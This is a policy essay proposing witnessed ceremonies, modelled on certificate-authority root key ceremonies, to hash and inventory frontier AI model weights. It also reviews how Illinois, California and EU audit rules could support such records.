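In an earlier case, the two sides never agreed on whether one model derived from another. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared the spread of the weights in each layer and argued that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE might derive from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Huawei rejected the claim a day after an entity called HonestAGI posted it online, and said it had developed and trained the model independently.

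### What the ceremony adds to an accusation

Upstage was lucky that it had kept good records and that people believed them. If its training software had logged the hash of each checkpoint when saving it, and a witness had recorded those hashes before anybody complained, the audience could have confirmed that Upstage hadn't prepared the checkpoints in response to the complaint.

A dated record can also help show which of two models came first, whereas a similarity test may show only that they are related. Either developer could have copied the other, or both could have started from the same public model, as many developers legally do. If the witness recorded one model in March 2027, and the other developer has no evidence that its model existed before June, it becomes much more plausible that the second developer copied the first.

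The witness can also make the test harder to rig. At the ceremony, the developer could choose the method, the inputs and the secret questions for any planted marks, and the witness could include a hash of those choices in her report. An accuser who brought different inputs two years later would have to explain why. The developer would have to plant the marks before the witness records the model, because planting them changes the weights.

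The record can help narrow down when the copy got out, but it can't show how. A copy that exactly matches the chosen checkpoint must have left after training produced that checkpoint. If it matches a checkpoint from three weeks earlier, and staff erased the only key to that checkpoint at the ceremony, somebody probably took it before then. The investigators can start with the people and machines that had access during those weeks, whereas Microsoft's investigators had to consider seven years.

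### A useful record that could mislead

The main argument for the ceremony is that it commits the developer to details that could later turn out to be wrong. If the developer tells a witness there are three copies and five later turn up, it has to explain the other two. Without a record, it could say there were always five. Harack and colleagues assume that some states will cheat only if they think they can get away with it, and definite statements give such a state more ways to get caught. This argument holds even if the witness can't find hidden copies, because contradictory evidence may come later from an auditor, an employee or a file on somebody else's server.

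The argument against holding a witnessed ceremony is that people may remember only that an independent witness attended. Suppose a hacker had copied the weights a month earlier. The witness would truthfully report the hash, the controls and the three copies, and an official who had been worried about theft might stop asking about it. In that case, the country would be worse off than if there had been no ceremony and the official had kept asking. A developer hiding a copy would gain even more, because it could answer every question with a genuine report.

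How likely this is depends partly on how the witness words her statement. She can defend "Staff showed me three copies, and I checked the hash of each" years later, whatever is discovered in the meantime. "There are three copies" is shorter and easier to quote in a press release, but she cannot know whether it is true.

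## Who would act as witness, and what would make developers accept one?

A CA needs an auditor's report on how it created a new root key to get the root into the main browsers, but AI developers need nothing similar to sell their models. The closest thing to such a requirement is a new Illinois law that makes the largest developers hire an auditor every year from 2028. If one of them agreed to a ceremony for its weights, the best witness would probably be a small team of people from a firm that already attends CAs' ceremonies and from an organisation that tests AI models.

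### Why CAs accept a witness

CAs follow the CA/Browser Forum's rules because the root programmes enforce them, starting when a CA applies to join a root store. Mozilla asks applicants for their complete audit history, beginning with the witness report, and Google collects the same report through CCADB.

A CA that skipped the ceremony can't make up for it later, so it would have to generate a new key and start its history again.

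CAs have good reason to believe a root programme's threat to refuse or remove a root. Refusing a new root doesn't break any website, because the root has no customers yet. Removing an established root is harder, but websites can get certificates from another CA, and Mozilla did stop trusting new certificates from WoSign.

When someone opens a website, the browser checks the site's certificate against its list of trusted roots. No company or agency makes a comparable check of where a chatbot's weights have been before customers see its answers.

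### What other industries needed

Mitch and colleagues compared security rules in several American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and card payments. They identified four elements that such a regime needs:

- an organisation in charge, with enough authority, money and expertise
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify that companies meet them
- a way to enforce them

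Regimes tend to work badly when one of these is weak. For years, the electricity industry's standards body couldn't compel companies to follow its standards, and some didn't fully follow them. Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005. In health care, the number of federal investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, dropping to 60 at one point, while data breaches rose sharply. In card payments, some of the tools used to scan companies' systems missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still got certificates. A careless witness at a ceremony for weights could likewise miss serious flaws and still approve it.

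The study also suggests that who is likely to set up a regime depends on whom a failure would harm. In electricity and card payments, one careless company could harm all the others, and the industries set their own rules. Where a failure could be catastrophic for outsiders, as at a chemical plant or nuclear reactor, the government intervened. CAs are more like the first group, because a careless CA can issue a false certificate for any other CA's customer. A stolen AI model would cost its developer money, but an attack planned with it would mostly hurt other people. Developers are therefore unlikely to create their own version of a root programme.

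One arrangement that Mitch and colleagues sketch would work somewhat like a root store. The US government would buy AI only from developers that had passed an outside assessment, and could suspend those that later fell short. It could do this through its purchasing rules, without a new law. But a developer depends less on federal contracts than a CA does on Chrome, so very strict conditions might just drive developers away. Federal agencies can also ignore the list of approved developers, whereas a browser applies its list automatically. When a similar programme for cloud services fell behind with approvals, some agencies used services that it hadn't approved.

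Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the regulated companies actually were, so they can't say which regime protects secrets best.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), probably only a handful of companies meet both thresholds today.

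From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover how the company protects "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by both insiders and outsiders. The Act doesn't define "unreleased", which could mean all weights that a company hasn't published, or only those of models that it hasn't launched. On the second reading, the duty to protect a model's weights would end on launch day, when the company copies them to many more machines.

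Once a year, an outside auditor must report on whether the company has substantially complied. As with a CA, the auditor mostly compares what the company did with what it wrote. The Act doesn't mention ceremonies or require anyone to count copies. But if a developer wrote a ceremony into its framework, it would have to hold one, and the auditor would have to check that it did. This is probably the easiest way to make a ceremony legally binding, since it needs no new law. The developer could later remove the ceremony, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

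A developer would also risk a penalty for lying about the ceremony. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could be penalized for hiding a fourth copy from the witness, but probably not for failing to mention a copy that a hacker had made without its knowledge.

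The Act does little about the theft itself. A developer must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a spy agency copied the weights and used them secretly, the state might never learn of it, even if the developer found out.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the bill covers, whereas a CA removed from the root stores can lose its whole business.

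| Element | Root keys | Weights in Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Root programmes | Attorney general, with the state's emergency management agency |
| Requirements | Baseline Requirements and root programmes' own policies | The developer's own framework, on topics set by the Act |
| Verification | Witness report and yearly audits | Yearly audits |
| Enforcement | Refusing or removing the root | Civil penalties |

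The Act may also not last in its present form. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers. As an example of how quickly legal authority can disappear, Mitch and colleagues cite the US government's power to enforce security standards at chemical plants, which expired in 2023.

### California, Europe and voluntary promises

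California has started by regulating the auditors. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out certain AI audits. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, much as Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office.

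An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer after the audit may therefore be reluctant to report problems.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Neither account of these laws mentions weights or any requirement that developers hire an auditor. The laws could still provide registered witnesses for a key ceremony.

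The European Union has a stronger sanction. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which is closer to removing a root than a fine is. Article 55 also covers weight security, because it requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. However, it doesn't require developers to let an outsider count the copies of a model.

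Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". People still disagree about how much access is sufficient, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI. The evaluators mainly test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, so a developer could presumably give them everything they need for that without showing them its backups.

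The same code requires a company to make someone responsible for checking how well it manages systemic risks, and to report the results to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that internal auditors can do this job. They report to the board and can see more than most outsiders, with less risk of a leak. A foreign government wouldn't accept them as witnesses, but they could keep the list of copies up to date between ceremonies.

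The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it faces no penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator would make a good witness because she would already know the systems and the staff, but the company would decide whether she could see its storage records.

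### How much one day can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, roughly the best that outside assessors do now, they examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

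A one-day ceremony is hard to place on this scale, because the witness can identify the file with almost no trust in the developer but has to rely on the developer's logs to find other copies. If she attended only that day, the ceremony as a whole would be at about AAL-1. If she also spent several weeks beforehand with the storage records and interviewed staff, it might reach AAL-2.

She would need AAL-4 to confirm that the developer isn't hiding a copy, and even that wouldn't rule out a theft the developer doesn't know about.

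Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to treat it as out of date once those conditions change. A witness could easily do this in her report. For example, she might write that if staff move a backup HSM or approve new software to receive the wrapping key, her findings about the controls lapse until an auditor reviews the change. The hash would stay valid, since it describes the file on the day of the ceremony.

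### What the witness would need

Much of the work resembles what CAs' auditors already do, such as following a script, checking an HSM's settings and keeping track of smart cards and backups. Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary IT and security auditing skills to transfer well to weight protection, whereas testing a model's behaviour needs scarce specialists.

BDO or Schellman would need help with other parts of the ceremony. Someone has to understand how a training cluster stores checkpoints, read the software that will receive the wrapping key, and test whether the checkpoint is the developer's best model. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test models for developers and could supply people to test the checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form a consortium when none of them has all the expertise.

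The Illinois Act requires auditors to have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, but doesn't mention specialists in hardware security. An auditor could perhaps qualify without employing anyone who can tell whether an HSM will export a key unencrypted.

The witness may also need a security clearance. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening evaluators and basing their access on their clearance. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the US government could open its vetting programmes to AI developers. But an American clearance would do little to reassure the Chinese government, for instance. If the record is meant to convince another state, that state may want to send its own witness, whom the developer would be especially reluctant to let near its storage.

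The developer's main worry will be that the witness could leak the weights. This has happened with outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A witness doesn't need a copy of the weights, so she couldn't leak them this way.

Hurel and colleagues rate kinds of access by how much each would help an attacker. The ratings, which they describe as indicative, draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Applied to a key ceremony, the ratings suggest that the most obvious danger is easier to control than the rest.

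**Hashing the file.** In the ratings, the risk of theft is high when an evaluator can read the weights. The witness's program has to read all 2.1 terabytes, but she needs only the 32-byte hash, so the developer can run the program on a machine that outputs nothing else. Even a malicious program would have to run about 66 billion times to leak the whole file 32 bytes at a time. The developer can also compute the hash with its own program and check that the two results match.

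**Testing the model.** The theft risk here is medium, because someone who can ask a model enough questions can train an imitation on the answers. A few hundred test questions would reveal very little, though.

**Checking the inventory** is the hard part. Access to a developer's computing infrastructure is rated high-risk both for stolen passwords and for access that continues after it should have ended. The developer could give the witness accounts that expire automatically, or have its own staff type the commands while she watches. Having staff type is safer, but they might steer her away from something, so she should choose which systems to search and be able to change her choice on the spot.

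### Cost, secrecy and the supply of auditors

The fees would be small for a company of this size. If four people each spent 30 working days on a ceremony, at an invented rate of $3,000 a day, the fees would come to $360,000. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of about 110 days between major model releases. A developer that held a ceremony that often would pay about $1.2 million a year, or a quarter of one per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois Act covers in full. The time of the developer's own engineers might cost more, especially if they had to stop copying the weights just before a launch.

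The public would have costs too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that running the register of auditors under an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. A list of every copy of the weights and its location would be very useful to a thief. The Illinois Act lets a developer keep the auditor on its premises, restrict her notes and stop her from taking anything away. The developer must publish her report, but can redact trade secrets and details that would weaken its security. According to the National Law Review, state officials get the full report, but the Act's wording lets the developer redact their copy as well.

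A developer would probably black out the locations of the copies, and might black out their number. If it hid the number, nobody outside could later point out that a fourth copy contradicts the report. A published hash of the complete report would help too, because an inspector who saw the full version years later could confirm that nobody had changed the number.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the Illinois audits because there are no national standards for them. Its representative said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. This complaint is fair when auditors judge whether a model is safe, but much less so for a ceremony, where the auditor can check that a hash matches or that an HSM won't work with two cards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits.

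He is probably right about ceremonies, because there would be few of them. If five developers each held three or four a year, there would be at most 20. Three teams could handle that many if each ceremony took one team six weeks.

But a small market makes it harder for the witness to be independent. A firm with five possible clients depends on keeping most of them. Under the Illinois Act, a developer can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other, but the developer can still hire someone else the following year. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and new ways of paying for audits. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the witness for each ceremony.

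### Why a developer might agree early

Some developers have accepted the idea of compulsory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0. A company that already spends heavily on security may welcome a rule that makes its competitors do the same.

A developer may also benefit from holding a ceremony before anyone requires it. A government might later demand a custody record going back to the end of training, much as Mozilla requires one going back to a root key's creation. A developer that hadn't held a ceremony couldn't create that record afterward. It would have to train a new model, which costs far more than generating a new key.
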